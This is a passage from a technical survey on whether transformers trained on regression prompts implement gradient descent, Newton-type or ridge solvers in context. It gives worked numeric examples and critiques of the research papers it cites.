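| 2 | 0.64, 0.08 | −1.32 | (0.36, 0.96) | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.512, 0.016 | −1.48 | (0.488, 0.992) | 1.48 |

The second weight is nearly right after two steps, while the first lags behind. The curvature of the loss, given by the eigenvalues of XᵀX, is 4 in the second direction and 1 in the first. The larger eigenvalue limits the step size (above 0.5 per example, the second weight would diverge), and the smaller one determines how long the first weight takes to converge. Their ratio, here 4, is the *condition number* κ. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, as *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) notes.

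The stacked version requires every example to attend to every other, including later ones. With the causal attention of a language model, the first example's residual could depend only on that example. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) argues that causal attention is a handicap for this reason. The restriction makes no difference in the small prompt, because its two inputs are perpendicular.

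On the one-example prompt x = 1, y = 1, a gradient step of size 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, nearly the same as the memorizing predictor with the list {−1, 0.5}. When x = 1, a step of size 0.8 matches ridge regression for every label, since both give a weight of 0.8y. At x = 2 and y = 1, however, the step gives 1.6 and ridge regression gives 0.47.

### The trained models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the task weights from a standard Gaussian, and added no noise to the labels. They compared the trained layer with the constructed one, using the step size that gave the constructed layer the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

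They measured agreement in three ways on 10,000 further tasks. The first measure was the distance between the two predictions. The other two used the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query input, which for a linear predictor is the weight vector the model implicitly uses. They compared the two weight vectors by the angle between them (cosine similarity) and by their distance. After training, agreement was almost perfect on all three measures.

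They also compared the trained matrices with the constructed ones. Scaling one matrix product up and the other down by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged, so they first corrected for scale. The trained matrices then looked just like the construction, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. These results are much better evidence about the mechanism than similar predictions are.

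Enlarging the inputs or the task weights beyond the training range made the trained layer and the gradient step worse together. The trained layer had learned to make its prediction in one pass, and when it and the gradient step were each applied many times in a row, both quickly diverged. When every update was scaled down to 75% of its size, both reduced the loss steadily, and equally fast, over 50 repetitions.

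Plain gradient descent did not describe the deeper models, which generally had a lower loss than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found a better match in a variant they call GD++, in which every layer also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γ Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ) xⱼ

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. In the small prompt, γ = 0.1 turns the inputs into (0.9, 0) and (0, 1.2) and the query into (0.9, 0.6). The curvatures fall from 1 and 4 to 0.81 and 1.44, and the condition number from 4 to about 1.8. The residuals are still a linear function of the new inputs, so the next layer can continue with a larger step. A single linear-attention head can shrink the inputs and take the gradient step together, because x and y have separate slots.

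A two-layer model that used the same weights twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. With five separate layers, the researchers had to tune η and γ for each layer, or ten numbers. GD++ then matched the model's predictions well, but averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss. This match is less impressive than the one-layer result because the researchers turned to GD++ when plain gradient descent did not fit, and then tuned it. But the trained matrices of a three-layer looped model contained the extra diagonal entries that the change of inputs requires. The trained value of γ also depended on the prompts, falling from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100, as Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ grew. GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for a matrix inverse, so it is close to the Newton-type methods that later became rival candidates.

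Two further experiments relaxed the setup. In the first, inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, and a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighboring token just before the loss dropped, which suggests it was copying each label next to its input. This worked only with softmax in the first layer. In the second, the researchers put a feed-forward block before the attention layer and trained the model on sine waves. The trained model behaved like a network that computes fixed features of the input and then adjusts its output weights with one gradient step.

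### Why one layer learns a gradient step

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked which weights minimize the training loss. They proved that for one linear-attention layer, Gaussian inputs and standard Gaussian task weights, one global minimum is a single step of *preconditioned gradient descent*. In this method, a matrix A multiplies the gradient, so that directions get different step sizes:

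ŵ = A · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The best A follows from a short calculation. Write Λ for the covariance matrix of the inputs and S for XᵀX/n, its estimate from the prompt. The labels are noiseless, so ŵ = ASw, and the expected squared error of the prediction is

E[(ASw − w)ᵀ Λ (ASw − w)]

Averaging over w and setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A = Λ E[S²]⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs, E[S²] = ((n+1)/n) Λ² + (tr Λ/n) Λ, where tr Λ is the sum of the variances. Therefore

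A = [ ((n+1)/n) Λ + (tr Λ/n) I ]⁻¹

This is Ahn and colleagues' formula. The harder part of their theorem is showing that no other weights for the layer do better.

The first term contains the input covariance. In a long prompt, A is close to Λ⁻¹, which evens out the curvature. The second term matters in short prompts, where S is a noisy estimate and a large step in a direction with little variance would mostly amplify the noise. If the inputs have variances 4 and 0.25 in two directions, the best multipliers with 1,000 examples are 0.25 and 3.93, close to the inverse variances of 0.25 and 4. With 10 examples they are 0.21 and 1.43, so the shorter prompt mainly reduces the step in the second direction.

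The trained layer uses the same A for every prompt because A is part of its weights, whereas ridge regression inverts a matrix computed from each prompt's inputs. This limits how accurate one layer can be. With n examples and d weights, when the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best step size is n/(n+d+1), and the error, scaled so that always answering zero scores 1, is (d+1)/(n+d+1). In the experiment of Garg and colleagues, with 20 weights and 40 examples, the best possible single step would have an error of 0.34. Their transformer reached 0.0006, so one step can't explain that accuracy.

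One linear-attention layer is also very limited in what it can compute. Its output at the query is a sum of terms, each multiplying two entries of an example token by an entry of the query. Each term therefore contains the label zero, one or two times. If w and −w are equally probable, the correct answer changes sign when all the labels do. Terms with no label or two labels keep their sign, so they only add error and the best layer drops them. Only a matrix times Σ yᵢxᵢ remains, which is a preconditioned gradient step from zero for any matrix. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) uses this argument in its proof, for noisy labels.

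The architecture and the symmetric prior had already ruled out nearly every other algorithm when von Oswald and colleagues found a gradient step in their trained layer. Their experiment still showed that training reaches the optimum, which *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) later proved for a suitable initialization.

### More layers and loops

The theory is less complete for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues found a global minimum for two layers, but only when the inputs have equal variance in all directions and the weights are restricted to a symmetric form that leaves the inputs unchanged. At this minimum, the model takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate.

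For any number of layers, they describe only certain *critical points*, settings of the weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Such a point can be a minimum or a saddle, and they prove that the loss can have several. Strictly, their theorems guarantee only points where the gradient is arbitrarily close to zero. In one family of these points, each layer takes a gradient step with a preconditioner proportional to Λ⁻¹. In a second family, each layer also transforms the inputs, which is GD++ when the variances are equal.

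In experiments with three-layer linear transformers trained on five-dimensional inputs with unequal variances, the loss fell almost to zero, and the learned preconditioners became proportional to Λ⁻¹. When the transformation of the inputs was also trained, the step sizes increased from layer to layer, which makes sense if the earlier layers have already evened out the curvature. These results suggest that the critical points are global minima, but there is no proof.

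For the multi-layer theorems, Ahn and colleagues gave the task weights the covariance Λ⁻¹ instead of I. Weights then tend to be larger in directions where the inputs vary less. With this prior, the best preconditioner for a single layer is Λ⁻¹ times n/(n+d+1), so prompt length now scales every direction by the same factor. For variances 4 and 0.25 and ten examples, the multipliers are 0.19 and 3.08, compared with 0.21 and 1.43 when the covariance is I. The inputs and the architecture are unchanged, so the difference comes from the assumed distribution of tasks.

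Looped transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, which suits an iterative algorithm. But they must use the same step size on every pass, and von Oswald and colleagues found that ten passes through one layer did worse than five separate layers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) summarizes later theoretical work showing that looped transformers still implement gradient descent on linear regression. It also cites experiments in which looped models with far fewer parameters did about as well as ordinary transformers.

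Another way to get many steps from one layer is to let the model write out its intermediate estimates. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the model has to output the task's weight vector w instead of a label. It adds its current estimate of w to the sequence as a new token, and the next pass through the single linear-attention layer improves it. According to *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), training the same architecture on this task can also lead to the heavy-ball method, a faster form of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

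### Tasks that are not centered on zero

The odd-and-even argument fails if the average task is not zero. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, drew the task weights from a Gaussian with mean w⋆. It is then sensible to start gradient descent at w⋆ instead of zero:

w = w⋆ − (η/n) Σᵢ (w⋆·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The construction can implement a gradient step from w⋆ if the query's label slot starts with the initial guess w⋆·x. With the usual zero in that slot, the layer has to build the guess out of products with the examples, and trained layers did worse than the gradient step even with more attention heads. Xie and colleagues proved that heads beyond d + 1 cannot lower the achievable loss. They instead use a trainable vector to fill the slot with a guess for each query, so that one head is enough to implement the step. They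 conjecture that the weights implementing it are the global optimum.

They also state a theorem for infinitely long prompts, that no weights of the original layer make the gradient of the loss zero unless w⋆ = 0. This conflicts with a direct calculation. With standard Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the best step from zero has an expected squared error of

(‖w⋆‖² + d)(d+1)/(n+d+1)

and the best step from w⋆ has d(d+1)/(n+d+1). For d = 10, n = 10 and ‖w⋆‖² = 10, the errors are 10.5 and 5.2. Both approach zero as the prompt gets longer. An error of zero is a minimum, and the gradient vanishes there, so the theorem can't hold as stated. The gap is real in prompts of ordinary length, but it closes in proportion to 1/n.

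Xie and colleagues suggest that initial guesses matter in language models too, since adding one to the prompt reduced two models' errors in rating how similar sentences are. Most earlier experiments with small models used tasks with a prior centered on zero, which hid the missing initial guess.

### Softmax attention

Replacing linear attention with softmax attention made the match with gradient descent worse. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not reach the loss of a gradient step, and they explain this with the approximation exp(a) ≈ 1 + a for small a. Here a is the inner product that gradient descent needs, but the 1 adds an unwanted offset by giving every example the same weight regardless of the query. A second head can subtract most of this offset, since exp(a) − exp(−a) ≈ 2a. They saw this kind of cancellation in the weights of a trained two-head layer, whose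 loss was much closer to that of gradient descent, though still higher.

One head may be enough when the prompt is very long. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, the output of a suitable softmax head points, in the limit of long prompts, in the same direction as one gradient step from zero on the expected loss. If keys and values are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the average of the values weighted by exp(q·k) equals the value-key covariance times q. Because the result concerns this limit and determines only the output's direction, it doesn't contradict the experiment with ten examples and uniform inputs.

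Others have looked for a kind of gradient descent that fits softmax better. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, used classification. They placed several class vectors at random on a sphere and labeled each input with the nearest one. On this task, linear attention can implement one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. For softmax attention they replaced inner products with a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures similarity and equals an inner product between transformed versions of the inputs. A gradient step from zero in the transformed space gives each class the score

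(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If all inputs have length one, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) is proportional to exp(x·x′/σ²), which is the numerator in softmax attention. They interpret the softmax denominator as part of a "context-adaptive learning rate".

With five classes, five-dimensional inputs and 100 examples, a trained softmax layer nearly matched this method, prompt by prompt, in loss, uncertainty and the probability it gave to the right class. Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the effects of the kernel width and the adaptive learning rate separately. A kernel step with the best fixed width and learning rate was about as accurate as the trained layer, but had a higher loss because it was less confident. A softmax layer with a fixed, poorly chosen kernel width gained little from its adaptive rate. Most of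 the advantage in accuracy over linear attention therefore came from learning the kernel width, which sets how close an example must be to influence the prediction.

This result is weaker evidence for gradient descent than its name suggests. A sum of labels weighted by similarity is also a kernel smoother, a standard statistical method that averages nearby labels and involves no optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer starting at zero. The adaptive learning rate also depends on where the query lies, so the layer effectively uses a different step size for each query. In ordinary gradient descent, the step comes first and the same weights are then applied to every query. I would need at least two steps to distinguish gradient descent from kernel smoothing, because the examples' residuals don't enter the calculation until the second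 step.

Zhang and Cao do get several steps from softmax attention, again for classification. The labels are +1 or −1, zᵢ stands for yᵢxᵢ, and the loss is L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ). Its gradient is −(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) zᵢ. A softmax head with −θ as its query and the zᵢ as keys and values computes

Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) zᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) = −∇L(θ)/L(θ)

The softmax denominator equals the loss up to a factor of n, so each layer takes an exact step of *normalized gradient descent*, which divides the gradient by the loss. This keeps the steps from shrinking as the fit improves. With more layers, the direction of θ approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples.

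Zhang and Cao also prove that training can produce such a layer, which they then loop. But they train it to imitate one step of gradient descent, so the proof doesn't show that a model trained only to predict labels would learn the algorithm. The layer learns normalized gradient descent even though its training targets come from the plain version, because the normalized version is the one softmax attention can express.

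### Context as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, drop nearly all the assumptions about attention. They consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward block whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone and a′ the output when the context is present. They define

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′, so the block with changed weights and no context gives the same output as the original block with context. For example, if W = 1, a = 2 and a′ = 3, then ΔW = 0.5, and 1.5·2 = 3. Of all the changes that do this, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has rank one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of blocks with residual connections, and in a ten-layer transformer the two computations agreed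 to about one part in a million.

The equation holds for any context, including random text, and for an untrained network. It also holds if a recurrent layer replaces attention. So it can't explain why some networks learn from examples and others do not. Dherin and colleagues make clear that the network never computes ΔW. Because ΔW depends on the query, the context generally doesn't correspond to one new set of weights.

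They also show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a sequence of weight updates that has the form of gradient descent, but every sequence of updates has this form. Any update from W to W + G is a gradient step, with step size h, on a linear loss whose gradient is −G/h. This loss always goes down, whether or not the predictions improve. For example, suppose the correct weight is 3 and an update moves the estimate from 2 to 1. With h = 1, this is a gradient step on the loss L(w) = w, which falls from 2 to 1, while the squared error (w − 3)² rises from 1 to 4.

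In a remark on the proposition, Dherin and colleagues themselves call the gradient form "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". They consider the particular gradient the substantive part of the result, since it measures how much each new token changes the attention output. To connect this gradient with the task, they choose special weights for linear attention and recover one gradient step on the squared error, much as von Oswald and colleagues do in their construction.

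They also ran an experiment in which they took a transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples that they put in the prompt. The test loss fell similarly under fine-tuning and the implicit updates, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This result does concern the task's loss, but it comes from models trained on regression and doesn't follow from the theorem. Similarity scores of this kind also need a baseline. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that in language experiments, even untrained models that showed no in-context learning had scores comparable to those of trained models.

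## Faster solvers as rival candidates

Once gradient descent has converged on a least-squares problem, it gives the same predictions as a solver that inverts XᵀX, so a transformer's final predictions can't show which of the two it runs. But the solvers need different numbers of steps. If each layer can perform only a few steps, the error remaining after each layer can indicate which kind of solver the model resembles.

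### Newton's iteration on a small matrix

In the prompt with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), the matrix S = XᵀX has eigenvalues 1 and 4. Each step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.2 per example, multiplies the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ by 1 − 0.2λ. This factor is 0.2 for λ = 4 and 0.8 for λ = 1, so after six steps 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.262 of the error in the λ = 1 direction remains.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed Newton's iteration for the matrix inverse as a rival. It improves an estimate M of S⁻¹:

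M₀ = αS,  Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

The weights after k iterations are MₖXᵀy. In a direction where S has eigenvalue λ and M has eigenvalue m, the remaining error is 1 − λm, and the update turns it into

1 − λ(2m − λm²) = (1 − λm)²

Each iteration therefore squares the error. With α = 0.1, the slower error starts at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

| Steps | Gradient descent, slower error | Newton's iteration, slower error |
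|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.001 |

Squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it, so Newton's iteration has no advantage for the first two steps. After that it improves much faster, and gradient descent needs 31 steps to match what Newton's iteration achieves in six. The starting scale α must be below 2/16 = 0.125 on this matrix. At exactly that value, which Fu and colleagues print, the estimate for the larger eigenvalue falls to zero after one iteration and stays there.

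Gradient descent generally needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, where κ is the condition number. Newton's iteration is a *second-order* method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and it needs about log κ + log log(1/ε) steps.

The two methods are closely related. If Newton's iteration starts from 0.2 times the identity matrix, k iterations give the same weights as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent with step size 0.2. Six iterations, for example, give the same predictions as 64 gradient steps for every query. So even with the intermediate predictions, one can't tell the methods apart without also counting the layers that produced them.

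### A gradient step and a ridge update

Akyürek and colleagues constructed weights that make a transformer carry out two algorithms. They first showed that a single layer can copy numbers to a later position, multiply small matrices, divide by a number, or take a weighted sum, and then they chained these operations together. For a gradient step on one example, the network copies x next to its label, computes w·x − y, multiplies the result by x, and subtracts a multiple of that from w. This takes a fixed number of layers and a hidden size (the length of the vector at each position) proportional to d.

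The second construction updates a ridge solution with one example. It uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the new inverse when a matrix A changes by xxᵀ:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

In the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 →" with a ridge penalty of 1, the inverse starts at 1. The first example changes it to 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the second to 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6. Multiplying 1/6 by Xᵀy = 15 gives the ridge weight of 2.5. No step inverts anything larger than a single number, but the network has to store the whole d × d inverse, so the hidden size grows with d².

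Both results show only that some weights could carry out a single step, and each further step needs another group of layers. Forty examples would take at least 40 layers, but the best model that Akyürek and colleagues trained had 16. That model can't be going through the examples one at a time as the constructions do.

They trained it on prompts of 40 examples with eight Gaussian weights. Without noise, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, divided by the dimension, was less than 0.01 at almost every prompt length. With fewer than eight examples, its predictions agreed with those of the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. When they added noise and varied both the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ², the model was always best described by ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, σ²/τ².

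Smaller models behaved differently. On noiseless data, the closest reference predictor depended on depth:

- With one layer it was a single gradient step, though the match was poor in absolute terms.
- With two to four layers it was ridge regression.
- With eight or more layers it was least squares.

Increasing the hidden size led to a similar shift. Models came close to ridge regression at a hidden size of 16 for problems with eight weights and 32 for problems with sixteen, well below the d² that the construction uses.

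Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as phases in which the model moves from one algorithm to another. A single solver that runs out of layers before it finishes would look much the same. On the matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 4, three gradient steps recover 0.49 of the correct weight in the flat direction (eigenvalue 1) and 0.99 in the steep one (eigenvalue 4). Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 recovers 0.5 and 0.8. Both fall short mainly in the flat direction, so an unfinished solver can resemble ridge regression even on noiseless data, where no penalty is needed. The reference algorithms in the study included one gradient step and one pass through the examples, but not a longer run of gradient descent, so the comparison couldn't test this explanation.

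They also trained probes on a model for four-dimensional problems. The probes recovered Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Small nonlinear networks recovered them better than linear probes did, although the constructions store both quantities linearly. As a control, they probed a transformer trained with the same weight vector in every prompt, which therefore had nothing to learn from the examples. The probes recovered Xᵀy much less well from this model. As with other probing results, it is unclear whether later layers use what the probes find. The order of the two quantities is also weak evidence about the algorithm, because gradient descent, the ridge formula and Newton's iteration all use Xᵀy to compute the weights.

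### One network, several estimators

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extended the constructions to least squares, ridge regression, the lasso, logistic regression and the training of two-layer neural networks. These results also show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and they use a ReLU function in place of the softmax. Most of the constructions use gradient descent. For a broad class of smooth convex losses, a transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L steps, with an error that grows only in proportion to L. A transformer that "implements ridge regression" in this sense takes many gradient steps toward the ridge solution without inverting a matrix.

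They also constructed transformers that choose between algorithms within a single prompt, in two ways. In the first, the network sets some examples aside, runs ridge regression with several penalties on the rest, and uses the penalty that best predicts the held-out examples. In the second, it computes a summary of the prompt before solving anything. For instance, it can check whether the labels look like classes or continuous numbers, then use logistic or linear regression accordingly.

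Bai and colleagues tested whether trained models have this ability by training one transformer on prompts with a noise level of either 0.1 or 0.5. The correct ridge penalty is 25 times larger at the higher level. With 20 examples, the model came close to the best possible error at both levels and beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained on only one level did well at that level and worse at the other.

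The result shows that the model adapts to the noise, but not that it selects an algorithm, since the Bayes predictor for this mixture adapts by averaging the two ridge predictions. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to adapt, in which a linear-attention layer can compute the sum of the squared labels, which grows with the noise, and shrink its prediction accordingly. The ridge solution also shrinks as the noise grows. For n standard Gaussian inputs, it is roughly the least-squares solution multiplied by n/(n + σ²), a factor that with 20 examples is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 5.

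Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on regression prompts with 20 examples, ten weights and a noise level drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. One baseline estimated the noise from the least-squares errors and then applied the exact ridge formula. Models with four layers beat this baseline when the maximum noise was 4 or more, and models with at least five layers matched or beat a version of it with two extra tuned settings. The researchers also restricted the layers to GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also changes the inputs. The restricted model, which had no term that depended on the size of the labels, did about as well as ridge regression with a single compromise penalty.

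### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues used the setup of Garg and colleagues, with a 12-layer transformer and up to 40 examples per prompt. They froze the trained network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer, so that every layer produced its own prediction for each query. They then ran each candidate solver for many steps and, for each layer, found the number of steps at which the solver's errors over all prompt lengths had the highest cosine similarity with that layer's errors.

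| Layer | Newton's iteration | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | about 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 to 17 | about 200 |
| 9 | 20 | converged | 900 or more |

Each layer corresponds to about three more Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient steps soon reaches the hundreds. If each layer took one gradient step, the gradient-step column would rise by two per row. At the last layer, the highest similarity was 0.994 for Newton's iteration and 0.987 for gradient descent, too close to be of much use for telling the methods apart. The scores are close partly because, with fewer than 20 examples, all converged solvers make the same unavoidable errors.

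The conjugate gradient column matters most for the dispute. Gradient descent with a fixed step is a weak comparison, because a transformer can learn a different step size for each layer. On the matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 4, a step of size 1 followed by a step of size 0.25 removes both errors completely, which beats Newton's iteration. Conjugate gradient chooses its directions and step sizes separately for each prompt, and no method that only adds up gradients reaches a lower loss on the examples in the same number of steps. The transformer moved from one conjugate gradient step at layer 3 to at least twelve at layer 7, so a method that only adds up gradients would need about three gradients per layer.

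Fu and colleagues also tested inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The input covariance had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, and its directions were redrawn for each prompt. The model still matched about 21 Newton iterations at the end, while gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps to converge. No fixed preconditioner can help here, because a matrix that evens out the curvature for one prompt won't do so for the next.

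The pattern held with one attention head per layer instead of eight, with 24 layers instead of 12, and with slightly noisy labels. When the labels came from small neural networks, the transformer again progressed much faster than gradient descent, but the similarity scores were considerably lower. An LSTM trained in the same way did not improve from layer to layer, so not every deep network trained on this problem makes steady progress through its layers. The LSTM's errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time.

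Fu and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, using three of the extra layers to set up M₀ and five to read out the prediction. By that count, a 12-layer model could do only four iterations, yet the trained one matched about 21. The construction also uses ReLU attention that can look ahead in the sequence, while the trained model used causal softmax attention. The construction proves that transformers can reach a second-order rate, but the trained model must reach it in some other way. The trained model's layers also advanced in step with BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the inverse curvature from successive gradients, and Fu and colleagues conclude only that the model approximates some second-order method.

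### The reply from modified gradient descent

Vladymyrov and colleagues later proved that GD++ is also a second-order method. With suitable settings for each layer, it reaches an error of ε in a number of layers proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), the same rate as Newton's iteration.

GD++ gains speed by changing the inputs to even out the curvature. The change turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². For the small matrix, with γ = 1/7, the eigenvalue 1 becomes (6/7)² = 36/49 and the eigenvalue 4 becomes 4·(3/7)² = 36/49. Both directions then have the same curvature, so a single gradient step of size 49/36 solves the problem. GD++ computes this correction from the prompt's own S, so unlike a fixed preconditioner, it works however the directions are rotated.

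That weakens the test with unequal variances, because the eigenvalues of the covariance were always 100 and 1, even though the directions changed from prompt to prompt. In a very long prompt (with S divided by the number of examples), one layer with γ = 1/111 would make the eigenvalues equal. In prompts of 40 examples, the eigenvalues of S scatter around 100 and 1, so one layer would not be enough, but a trained network could still be tuned to those two values. Drawing new eigenvalues for each prompt as well would have made the test harder.

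Fu and colleagues responded in a footnote that the theorem supports their own claim, since GD++ gets its speed by implicitly approximating the inverse. The two sides disagree mostly about what to call GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues presented it as a form of gradient descent, but its rate of convergence is like that of Newton's iteration. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) describes another iteration, called EAGLE, that was recovered from trained linear transformers. EAGLE is closely related to Newton's iteration and, in two of the settings studied, also depends only logarithmically on the condition number.

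The experiments rule out one plain gradient step per layer in these 12-layer models, with or without a fixed preconditioner. They also make it unlikely that each layer computes one gradient and the model combines these with well-chosen step sizes. The remaining candidates are methods that correct for the curvature of each prompt, and the experiments don't show which one the models use. Each layer may match three Newton iterations simply because training can adjust it to the eigenvalues typical of its data, whereas Newton's iteration has no free settings after its starting scale.

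### When depth helps

In all these accounts, more layers help because they allow more steps. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, found a case where extra layers don't help because of the usual Gaussian prior. They fixed the total amount of information a model may collect from the examples, say at eight numbers. A one-layer model collects all eight at once, while an eight-layer model collects one per layer and can use the earlier numbers to decide what to collect next.

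With Gaussian weights, choosing each direction after seeing the earlier results doesn't help. The uncertainty that remains after a measurement depends on the direction measured but not on the result, so the best eight directions can be chosen in advance. Trained models had about the same loss whether they had one layer or many.

Raj and Reddy then designed a prior for which the results of earlier measurements do matter. Each task corresponds to a path through a binary tree with eight levels. Every branching point has a weight, but only the weights on the path are nonzero, and their signs determine whether the path goes left or right. A deep model can measure the weight at the root, use its sign to find the next branching point on the path, and measure the weight there. A one-layer model can't use earlier measurements to find the path. It can measure the sum of all the weights at one level,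 since only one of them is nonzero, but the sum also collects noise from all the others. At the noise level in their calculations, this hides the path after about three levels, compared with about six when the measurements follow the path.

The trained deep models beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute but fell short of the ideal step-by-step search. To test the mechanism, Raj and Reddy ran an eight-layer model on a prompt from one path and, from a chosen layer onward, replaced its keys with those from a prompt for another path. The loss rose sharply when the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It barely changed when the paths were close together or the replacement began late. These results are consistent with the early layers determining what the later ones attend to.

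This is consistent with the results of Fu and colleagues, who also used Gaussian weights and found that every layer up to about the ninth improved the prediction. Raj and Reddy's theory assumes infinitely long prompts whose inputs vary equally in all directions, so a single gradient step gives the weights, apart from noise. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, with 20 weights and at most 40 examples, S differs from prompt to prompt, and the network must solve a system of equations to find the weights. Raj and Reddy cite work by Bordelon and colleagues in which depth helps linear attention for a similar reason, when the covariance of the inputs changes between prompts.

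When the regression has one input variable and an intercept, the equations are simple enough for a network to solve without iterating. The least-squares slope is C/V, where V is the variance of the inputs in the prompt and C is their covariance with the labels. Attention can compute both, but it has no operation for dividing one by the other. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses layer normalization for the division, a standard component that rescales a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. In this two-layer construction, the first layer subtracts the means. The second produces a vector dominated by the entries V and −V, so its standard deviation is proportional to V, and normalizing the vector divides the small entry that contains C by V. A mask keeps the query out of the averages.

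Hagiwara trained ten such networks on prompts of 50 examples, with the least-squares prediction as the target, and checked whether the scaling in the second layer followed 1/V. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. Closer analysis of one of these showed that its output was almost exactly the least-squares formula, its training target. Another run had a correlation of just 0.35 but a slightly lower error than the run with the highest correlation, 0.99. Training can therefore produce the closed form, but apparently it usually doesn't, and the networks can be accurate without it.

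The choice of data made the division easy to avoid, because with 50 standard Gaussian inputs, V is usually within about 20% of 1 and C alone is a fair estimate of the slope. Four gradient steps with the best step size reached an average squared error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the most accurate network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for four gradient steps, but suggests that larger networks might use gradient descent.

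## Comparing the model's predictions with the candidates

A *reference predictor* is a candidate algorithm that researchers run on the same prompts as the model. They need to fix every detail of it, such as the ridge penalty, step size or prior, before they look at the model's predictions, because a reference tuned afterwards can match almost anything. They then measure how far the model's predictions are from each reference's at every prompt length, and compare these distances with the distances between the references. If ridge regression and the memorizing predictor are 0.01 apart on the chosen prompts, a model that is 0.01 from ridge regression could be running either of them, or something else.

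Prompt length matters because the candidates' predictions may diverge only gradually as the prompt gets longer. For example, one predictor of coin flips might have a prior limited to two coins (20% and 80% heads), while another has a uniform prior over the probability of heads. Their predicted probabilities of heads differ by only about 0.01 after one head, but by 0.06 after five heads in a row. A study that stopped after one flip would find that a model running either predictor matched both.

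### Three measures of disagreement

When the model outputs a number, the usual measure is the mean squared difference between its predictions ŷₖ and those of the reference:

Δ = E [ (1/ℓ) Σₖ (ŷₖ − ŷₖʳᵉᶠ)² ],  k = 1, …, ℓ

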